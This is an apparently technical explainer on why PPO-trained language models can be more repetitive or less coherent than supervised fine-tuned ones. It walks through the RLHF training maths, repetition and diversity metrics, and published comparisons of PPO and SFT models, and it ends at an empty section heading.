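# Why language models trained with PPO can be more repetitive or less coherent than supervised fine-tuned ones

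## How does PPO train a language model, and where does the supervised model come in?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model acts, a scoring rule grades the outcome, and PPO makes the actions that led to good grades more probable, in steps of limited size. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using grades from a second model that predicts which text people will prefer. This method became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the early chat assistants, including ChatGPT.

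People mostly like the output of language models trained with PPO. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Human judges preferred a small PPO model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. But PPO can also leave a model more repetitive or less coherent than the supervised model it started from. The reasons lie in the details of a three-stage procedure: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, training a reward model on human comparisons, and then PPO.

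### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The GPT-2 model in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. For any stretch of text the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole completion (the text a model produces in answer to a prompt) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

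$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the completion, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so the language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$.

The program that draws the tokens can first divide all the logits by a number, the temperature. Take two candidate tokens whose logits differ by 1. At temperature 1 they have probabilities of 73% and 27%; at temperature 0.5 the gap between the logits doubles and the split becomes 88% to 12%. At temperature 0 the program always picks the top token. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

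$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The 73/27 split has an entropy of 0.58 nats, and the 88/12 split has 0.37. A choice with only one possible outcome has zero entropy, and a uniform choice over GPT-2's whole vocabulary has 10.8 nats.

Temperature changes how tokens are sampled without changing the model's weights. Training can lower the entropy of the model's distribution, so two models sampled at the same temperature may still differ considerably in how varied their text is. Published studies also use different temperatures. Stiennon and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0 in their final human evaluations because that gave better summaries than higher settings. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 into the model before reinforcement learning on their style tasks, so sampling at "temperature 1"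 in those runs uses a sharper distribution than the original model's.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A freshly pretrained model continues text of any kind. SFT turns it into a model that answers, by training it on prompts paired with human-written answers. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability that the model gives to each token the person wrote:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

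A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training lowers the total loss by raising the probability of each token the person wrote.

Stiennon and colleagues list several faults in this objective. It doesn't distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to put probability on all the demonstrations, including weak ones. Finally, the model trains on prefixes that people wrote but has to continue its own when generating text, and these can differ from the ones it saw in training.

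The pressure to cover every demonstration is also useful because it trains the model to match the variety in human writing. If half the demonstrators open an answer one way and half another, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives each opening a 50% probability. Neither of the two later stages directly rewards this match.

### The reward model

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the second stage they therefore look at completions of the same prompt and pick the better; Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model began as a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$. Its loss for one comparison is

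$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the completion the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. A gap of 1 between two scores amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the better one 73% of the time; a gap of 2 means 88%.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so only the differences between scores have meaning. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The labels are also noisy. On a sample of comparisons, the researchers in that study agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). PPO then maximises an estimate of a preference on which people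 often disagree.

### One PPO update

PPO trains a copy of the SFT model, called the policy. A second copy, whose weights stay frozen, serves as the reference policy. In Stiennon and colleagues' set-up, the SFT model also supplied summaries for the human comparisons and the starting weights for the reward model. The value function, a fourth network described below, started from the reward model's weights, so all four networks descend from the SFT model. The policy and the SFT model are identical before the first update, so any later difference between their completions at the same sampling settings comes from PPO training.

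The updates aim at a high score with a deduction for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To compute the divergence, we draw completions from the policy, take the natural log of how much more probable each is under the policy than under the reference, and average the results, which gives a value in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a policy splits 90/10 between two tokens and the reference splits 60/40, the divergence is 0.23 nats. Swapping the policy and the reference gives 0.31, so the order matters. The coefficient β sets the penalty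 per nat, and the policy that would maximise the whole expression is the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Summing over all possible completions is infeasible, but the divergence over a whole completion equals the expected sum of the divergences at its individual tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives this identity and describes how it lets training code apply the penalty token by token.

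At the start of each PPO update, the current policy generates completions for a batch of prompts, and the code stores the probability the policy gave each token. The policy that produced the batch is called the "old policy" for the rest of the update. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used 512 completions per batch and about 2 million over a whole run.

Next the reward model scores each completion, and the code turns that one number into a reward for every token:

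$$r_t = -\beta\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bracket is the per-token KL penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets β to 0.05. At that value, a token that is 0.4 nats more likely under the policy than under the reference (about one and a half times as probable) lowers the reward by 0.02. Fifty such tokens lower it by 1.0, which is as much as the score gap that corresponds to a 73% preference. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference raises the reward slightly. Averaged over the policy's own samples, these increases can never exceed the reductions, because KL divergence is never negative.

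The score arrives only at the last token because the reward model was trained only on finished texts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, explains that the reward model's loss applies only to its output at the end-of-text token, so its outputs partway through a text are untrained. The score is therefore undefined for a completion that reaches the length limit without producing an end-of-text token, and the code substitutes a fixed −1.

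A single grade at the end leaves open which tokens deserved it. This is the job of the value function, which predicts at every position how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the prediction before it. The calculation takes the surprise at each token and adds a fading share of the surprises after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

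$V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and λ is usually 0.95. The general formula in Schulman and colleagues also discounts later rewards, but RLHF code almost always turns this discount off. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the score applies to the whole completion, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less weight.

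Suppose a three-token completion gets a score of 1.00:

| Token | KL penalty | Score | Prediction before the token | Surprise δ | Advantage at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | none | 0.50 | +0.38 | +0.47 |
| Second | 0.00 | none | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Third | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.21 | +0.21 |

The prediction fell from 0.90 to 0.80 after the second token, but that token still gets a positive advantage because the ending was better than predicted. With λ at 0, its advantage would be −0.10 and training would make it less likely. Whether training makes a given token more or less likely can therefore depend on λ and on the accuracy of the value function's predictions, so poor predictions can themselves cause faults. Many implementations then rescale the advantages in a batch to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, which makes an advantage of +2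 a strong signal.

Now the weights change. After the first gradient step the policy no longer matches the old policy that generated the batch, and PPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio for every token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The quantity that PPO maximises is the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

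where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. Say a token has an advantage of +2 and an earlier step has already carried its ratio to 1.3. Without clipping it would contribute 1.3 × 2 = 2.6. The clipped version is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, the minimum of the two is 2.4, and that figure stays the same if the ratio climbs further. The gradient is zero and the token gets no further push. The other combinations work out as follows.

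| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no further push up |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | push up continues |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | push down continues |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no further push down |

Clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability ratio has passed the limit in the direction that improves the objective, but keeps the gradient if the ratio has moved the wrong way. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as removing the incentive to leave the range, but a token with a ratio of 1.3 can still drift to 1.4 because the gradients of other tokens change the same weights. Clipping still made a large difference in the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks. With scores scaled so that a random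 policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

The code repeats the gradient step a few times on the same batch (Ziegler and colleagues made four passes) and trains the value function to predict the rewards received. Schulman and colleagues also allow for an entropy bonus, an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out, though they left it out of their robot experiments. The code then discards the batch, makes the new policy the old policy, and starts sampling again.

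*DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses SFT and PPO as one formula, in which the gradient of each token's log-probability is multiplied by a weight. In SFT, the weight is always 1 and the text comes from people. In PPO, the policy generates the text, and the weight depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. PPO therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a phrasing that the policy never samples, however good it is, but repeatedly raises the probability of one that appears often in high-scoring completions.

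### Clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to another model. Clipping compares the policy with the old policy, the version that generated the current batch. The KL penalty compares it with the reference policy, which is the SFT model and normally stays fixed for the whole run. *Back to Basics* (2024) warns that the old policy and the reference policy are different models. Schulman and colleagues also tested a variant of PPO with a "KL penalty", but theirs replaces clipping and measures divergence from the old policy, not from an SFT model, which their robots didn't have.

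Clipping limits how much each batch encourages the model to change, but it doesn't limit the total change over a run. If a token starts with a probability of 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch, the most that clipping encourages, its probability is about 0.04 after twenty batches and close to 1 before the fortieth. A run of 2 million completions in batches of 512 has about 3,900 batches.

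The KL penalty discourages this drift from the reference but does not cap it. When the policy gives the same token a probability of 0.04, the token's log-probability is 3.6 nats higher than under the reference. With β at 0.05, the penalty therefore subtracts 0.18 from the reward each time the policy produces the token. If the token raises the score by more than 0.18, training will still favour it.

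Clipping has no effect in many language-model runs. Lambert notes that practitioners often take just one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 when the code computes the gradient, so no token can fall outside the clipping range, and any restraint in the objective has to come from the KL penalty.

### GRPO, the variant in most recent experiments

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps PPO's ratio and clip and drops the value function. That network is usually about as large as the policy, so it costs a lot of memory, and with a score only at the last token it is hard to train well. GRPO instead samples a group of completions for the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments, and compares them with each other:

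$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four completions score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6. Every token in a completion receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy or redundant sentence in a high-scoring completion as strongly as the step that produced the high score. With a value function, PPO can at least in principle give the two different advantages.

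The KL penalty moves too. GRPO takes it out of the per-token reward and puts it straight into the loss, with a different estimate of the divergence:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

This penalty is never negative. A token 0.4 nats more likely than under the reference is penalised by 0.07 nats, and one 0.4 nats less likely by 0.09. In PPO's version, the penalty for the less likely token is negative, which raises the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, notes that PPO's penalty may also have the side effect of limiting the length of answers, because PPO maximises the sum of the token rewards and the penalties add up along the completion.

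GRPO has its own length effect, which depends on how the loss is averaged. The original version averages over the tokens of each completion first, then over the group. With equal advantages, each token of a failed 1,000-token completion therefore gets a tenth of the downward push that each token of a failed 100-token completion gets. *PrAg-PO* (2026) uses the form now common in RL libraries, which pools all the tokens in the group and weights them equally.

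## What counts as repetition and what counts as incoherence?

A user who calls a model repetitive may mean that it repeats a point within one answer or that it begins many answers the same way. These faults can have different causes, and a metric that detects repetition within an answer can miss repeated openings across answers. The term "incoherent" is just as broad. The examples below are invented replies to the question "How do I keep basil alive indoors?"

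| Fault | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Within-completion repetition | Put the pot on a sunny windowsill. A sunny windowsill gives basil light, and for light a sunny windowsill is best. |
| Loop | Water it when the soil is dry. (And so on to the length limit.) |
| Low per-input diversity | Three samples: "Basil loves light, so start with a sunny windowsill." "Basil loves light, so begin with a sunny windowsill." "Basil loves light, so choose a sunny windowsill." |
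| Low across-input diversity | "Great question! Here are some key things to keep in mind." A question about tax returns gets the same opening. |
| Garbled words | Keep the basil unpotten by lighten window, moistly the. |
| Disconnected sentences | Basil needs six hours of light a day. For this reason, most pots are round. The winter was therefore mild. |
| Unfinished answer | Basil needs three things: light, regular water and |

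Low diversity is a property of a set of completions, so a reader can't detect it from one answer. A model could answer one prompt with sixteen completions that each loop on a different phrase, which would count as high per-input diversity, or with sixteen well-written answers that are nearly identical. Diversity also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature 0, any model's samples for a given prompt are identical.

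### Repetition inside one completion

The usual measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, define the repeated n-gram rate of a completion as

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If each of the seven words in the table's looping sentence counts as a token, one copy has four 4-grams, all different, so the rate is 0. Three copies have 18 4-grams but only 7 different ones, so the rate is 0.61. With ten copies, the rate is 0.90.

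Human-written Wikipedia text had a 4-gram rate of 0.006 in these experiments, against 0.442 for a language model that always picked its most likely token. One completion that kept repeating the word "Portuguese" scored 0.744. Another, a sports biography in which every sentence followed the same template with a new date, scored only 0.277, though a reader would notice the pattern at once. An answer that keeps restating its point in different words can score zero.

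An average also doesn't distinguish a little repetition in every completion from a bad loop in one of twenty. Either can produce a mean rate of 0.05, so loops need to be counted separately. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) counts a text as looping if it ends with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times in a row. By that definition, 74% of GPT-2's texts looped when the program always chose the most likely token, compared with 0.3% of human texts. The definition requires exact repetition, so it misses loops in which a number changes each time.

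### Why longer texts look less varied

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. For one completion, it equals one minus the repeated n-gram rate. But researchers often apply it to single words or to a pool of completions, and in those cases length distorts it badly.

If an SFT model's answer has 80 words, 60 of them different, and a PPO model's answer has 240 words, 120 of them different, distinct-1 is 0.75 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Suppose the PPO answer consists of three 80-word blocks that share 30 common words, such as "the", "and" and "basil", and each block also has 30 words found in no other block. Each block then has 60 different words and scores 0.75, the same as the SFT answer, but the whole PPO answer has 30 + 3 × 30 = 120 different words and scores 0.50. This can happen without either answer repeating a single phrase.

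PPO often changes the length of answers, which can bias a comparison with the SFT model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, warn that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs and that most diversity metrics vary with length. They based their diversity results on short summaries; on general instructions, where answers are longer, their metrics showed no meaningful differences. Shorter outputs can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. RL sometimes shortened the stories in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which would have made them look more varied, so the researchers added a length penalty to the GRPO reward to keep the lengths comparable.

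Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). It replaces the total in the denominator with the number of different tokens that we would expect from $C$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of different tokens. Liu and colleagues recommend a common vocabulary size such as 30,522. With that value, the two answers above score 0.751 and 0.502, so the correction does almost nothing. Random draws from such a large vocabulary would hardly ever repeat a word in 240 tries, whereas real text repeats "the" constantly. The correction matters only for large pools. If 500 answers grow from 80 to 240 words each, the denominator of distinct-1 triples, but that of EAD rises by only about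 a third. For sixteen 240-word answers to one prompt, the usual scale of a per-input test, EAD changes the single-word score by about 6%. EAD isn't always stable even on large sets, since Liu and colleagues found that it still fell with length on Twitter data.

Other corrections compare equal amounts of text. A moving average averages the ratio of different words to all words over fixed-size windows, and would score both answers in the example about equally. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) instead rank a text's diversity against that of other texts of the same length. They also found that the bias can get into training data. When they picked preferred stories for high entropy without controlling length, those stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

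*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that diversity scores are not meaningfully comparable when texts differ in length, and tries cutting all texts to the length of the shortest. This is crude, and it has a particular drawback for PPO models because it removes the ends of completions, where loops usually occur.

### Comparing completions with each other

Measuring diversity requires a choice of which completions to pool. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 completions for each of 500 prompts and applied the same metric $D$ in two ways:

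$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(\{y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,16}\}\big), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\big(\{y_{1,1}, \dots, y_{N,1}\}\big)$$

$N$ is now the number of prompts, and $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th completion of prompt $i$. The per-input score averages over sets of completions of the same prompt, and the across-input score uses one completion from each prompt.

The simplest metrics for $D$ count shared wording. Self-BLEU measures each completion's n-gram overlap with all the others, then averages the scores; a high average means low diversity. It detects near-identical answers and, across prompts, stock phrases, but it misses paraphrases and any loop whose phrase appears in no other completion. A pooled EAD score falls both when one completion loops and when the completions resemble each other, so it can't distinguish the two faults on its own. To find stock phrases,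 *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends a self-repetition score, which counts how many other outputs contain each 4-gram of a text. The same study also uses gzip to compress all the outputs together, because redundant text shrinks more.

Sentence-embedding distance is meant to measure differences in content. A separate model turns each completion into a vector $e_i$, and the score for $K$ completions is one minus their average cosine similarity:

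$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Stories can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in content. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared stories from the pretrained Olmo 3 model with those from a reasoning model trained from it. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They interpret this as varied phrasing of the same content. Loops in the pretrained model's stories could also have lowered its EAD, but they would not explain the fall in embedding distance.

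Natural language inference (NLI) diversity uses a classifier that predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions raise the score and entailments lower it. The metric can detect when several answers take the same position in different words. But "basil needs full sun" and "keep basil out of the sun" also count as diverse, even if the contradiction is just an error. On contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether contradictions reflected a range of opinions or incoherence.

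Garbled text can score well on many of these measures. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 sampled at temperature 1 often wrote gibberish, yet its self-BLEU was 0.28, slightly more diverse than human text at 0.31. An SFT model that produces more broken answers than a PPO model may therefore look more diverse partly because of them. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, weight the distance between two completions by their quality:

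$$d(y, y') = q(y)\, q(y')\, \big(1 - \text{sim}(y, y')\big)$$

For stories, a language model grades both quality $q$ and similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A completion with zero quality adds nothing to the diversity score, however unusual it is. This suits someone who wants many usable ideas, but it is less suitable for finding out how PPO changed the output distribution, because a rise in quality can offset a real narrowing among the good answers.

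### Why low perplexity can mark a loop

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Under the reference policy it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens had a (geometric) average probability of one in ten. Garbled words raise perplexity because they are improbable. Repetition often lowers it, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee good prose. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, and in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), a single earlier occurrence of a sentence made its repetition more probable in over 90% of cases. Further copies raised the probability again.

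Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.1 the first time the sentence appears and 0.9 each time it repeats. One copy has a perplexity of 10. Ten copies have a perplexity of about 1.4, because 90 of the 100 tokens are easy to predict. Clear, conventional prose also has low perplexity, so low perplexity doesn't distinguish it from repetitive text.

Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.4 for human text, 22.7 for GPT-2 samples at temperature 1, and 1.5 for text GPT-2 generated by always choosing the most likely token, which contained many loops. They argue that the perplexity of generated text should be close to that of human text, not as low as possible. An average near 12 can still be misleading, because a mixture of loops and gibberish can produce it.

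Perplexity is also a poor test of whether sentences connect. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) joined random picks from the ten most frequent 4-grams in a Wikipedia dataset. GPT-2 gave the result a perplexity of 4.5, against 25.6 for real paragraphs. They also found that models give better scores to their own output. For example, the smallest GPT-2 scored text from a small GPT-2 better than text from a large one. The reference policy is normally the SFT model, so its perplexity is not a neutral way to compare SFT with PPO. Using a third model avoids that bias, but repetitive loops can still get low perplexity. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) scored altered outputs with a stronger model than the one under study, and perplexity still disagreed with coherence scores.

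### Coherence as people and model judges rate it

Human readers can recognise all three kinds of incoherence in the table, including fluent sentences that don't follow from one another. But a rater who sees one completion at a time can't detect diversity loss. Raters also have trouble judging diversity directly, because people tend to confuse it with quality, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* notes, citing earlier work.

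Automatic counts are a weak substitute for such ratings. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 human-written and 100 AI-written stories on eleven qualities, including fluency, effectiveness and originality. Most correlations between these ratings and seven automatic metrics, including EAD, perplexity and embedding diversity within a story, were between −0.2 and 0.2.

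A model judge is a language model that grades text according to written instructions. It can assess whether an argument holds together, which n-gram counts can't do, and it is much cheaper than human raters. But the judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for both fluency and creativity, while human raters gave the same stories averages of 3.6 and 3.3. A judge that gives every completion top marks can't show whether PPO made a model's text better or worse. Some automatic judges are also easy to fool. In a test by He and colleagues, UniEval, an evaluator from 2022, gave a coherence score of 0.903 to a sentence saying only that it was a coherent and consistent summary, and 0.897 to real human summaries.

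Unfinished answers need a separate check. Several reference-based metrics that He and colleagues tested, including versions of ROUGE and BERTScore, did not give truncated summaries lower scores. Truncation also barely changes perplexity, because the tokens before the cut are just as predictable. The direct method is to count completions that reach the length limit without an end-of-text token, then generate them again with a higher limit. An answer that was only long will finish, but one stuck in a loop will usually keep repeating until it reaches the new limit.

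## Do PPO models repeat themselves more than supervised models?

Most comparisons of PPO and SFT models measure how similar separate completions are. Several find that PPO makes completions of the same prompt more alike, sometimes drastically. Hardly any measure repetition within a single completion.

### Sixteen summaries of one post

Kirk and colleagues trained both kinds of model for Reddit summarisation, so the two differ only in the PPO stage. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 posts with summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons Stiennon and colleagues released, and ran PPO with β at 0.05. Both models summarised each of the same 500 posts 16 times at temperature 1.

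PPO greatly reduced per-input diversity on two of the three metrics, the adjusted n-gram count (EAD) and sentence-embedding distance. There was no meaningful difference in NLI diversity, which is based on contradiction and entailment.

The plots for LLaMA come without exact figures, but Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, a weaker family of models also from Meta, and published those scores in full. The per-input results are:

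| OPT model size | EAD, SFT | EAD, PPO | Embedding distance, SFT | Embedding distance, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would have an EAD of about 0.06, because they contain only a sixteenth as many different word sequences as sixteen entirely different summaries. The largest PPO model scored 0.07, so it wrote almost the same summary every time. Loops within each summary could not alone explain the tiny embedding distance between summaries. By the same arithmetic, the smaller PPO models produced two or three summaries' worth of different text in sixteen attempts, while the SFT models produced about thirteen.

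PPO narrowed the range of outputs even when the reward model was no better than chance. The reward model for the smallest OPT model picked the summary that people preferred only 48% of the time, and PPO still cut EAD from 0.81 to 0.15. So at least some of the narrowing seems to come from optimising a fixed score, whether or not that score matches what people like.

### Summaries of different posts

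PPO had a much smaller effect on across-input diversity. On LLaMA, the PPO model scored slightly lower than the SFT model on EAD and embedding distance. Kirk and colleagues still regard this gap as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model tend towards one style whatever the prompt.

They also tested whether the reward model alone could cause the drop in variety under PPO. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n completions from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. With n at 16, the selected summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, measured by both n-grams and embeddings. The reward model's preferences therefore don't fully explain the drop. This test is limited, though, because choosing among 16 samples can only pick text that the SFT model already produces fairly often, whereas hundreds of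 PPO updates can move the policy much further.

The across-input effect seems less general in the OPT results. In the 125-million-parameter model, EAD fell from 0.86 with SFT to 0.69 with PPO, but at every larger size the two were within 0.01. Embedding distance was 0.02 to 0.05 lower after PPO at the three middle sizes. At 6.7 billion parameters it was 0.73 for both models and slightly lower, at 0.71, for best-of-n, which here chose from 64 samples.

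The sixteen nearly identical summaries of a single post came from that 6.7-billion-parameter model, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. A user would have noticed the repetition at once by pressing "regenerate", but not by asking for one summary each of a hundred posts.

### Instructions instead of summaries

The gap is smaller on general instructions, where Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference. For this comparison, they used models released with AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for learning from preferences, instead of training their own.

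Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) revisited this question in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, using LLaMA-7B and 16 answers per prompt. PPO and SFT were about equally diverse when averaged over three metrics similar to those of Kirk and colleagues, but PPO was less diverse by embedding distance alone.

Embedding distance also fell with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and with KTO, a related method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. The exception was ORPO, which keeps the SFT loss as part of its objective.

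Length probably doesn't explain this result, since the PPO model of Janiak and colleagues was no wordier than their SFT model. A difference in training data might explain part of it, because the SFT model had trained only on general instructions, while the preference training added safety examples.

### Repetition inside an answer

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts*, conclude that RLHF makes text longer and more repetitive. For instruction following, they used the AlpacaFarm models, on which Kirk and colleagues found no difference. The win rates below are the shares of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

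| | Base model | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams (higher is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Embedding similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Win rate | 1.1% | 9.4% | 20.6% |

Output length alone could produce this ranking, so the drop from 0.24 to 0.18 is weaker evidence of repetition than it looks. Xu and Zubiaga mention no correction for length, and their SFT model's outputs were about three times as long as the base model's. The PPO model's were longer still.

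One of their own examples shows how much length affects distinct-1. Asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in 6 words, the SFT model in 35 and the PPO model in 85. The answers scored 1.00, 0.91 and 0.67 respectively. The gap between the SFT and PPO scores mostly reflects length, since the first two sentences of the PPO answer, which are also 35 words long, score 0.89. No run of four words occurs twice in any of the three answers. The PPO answer is longer because it goes on to discuss watering and sunlight, which the question didn't ask about, so a reader might fairly call it padded but not repetitive.

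The published scores also probably pool answers to many prompts. Xu and Zubiaga note that the base model tended to answer very briefly, and a short sentence with no repeated word scores close to 1, not 0.42. If the scores are pooled, they can't isolate repetition within an answer.

The embedding scores, however, show that the PPO model's answers were slightly less similar to each other (0.07) than the SFT model's (0.09). This difference is too small to be strong evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that PPO narrowed the content of these answers.

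As further evidence, Xu and Zubiaga found that PPO text was easier for software to recognise as machine-written. Their measure was the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one. For the detector Fast-DetectGPT, it rose from 0.80 on SFT answers to 0.91 on PPO answers, which they attribute to length and repetition. But the detectors generally did better on long texts, so length alone may explain the rise. And on questions from the Stack Exchange forums, for which Xu and Zubiaga trained their own models, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.84 after PPO.

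### How much of the narrowing comes from PPO?

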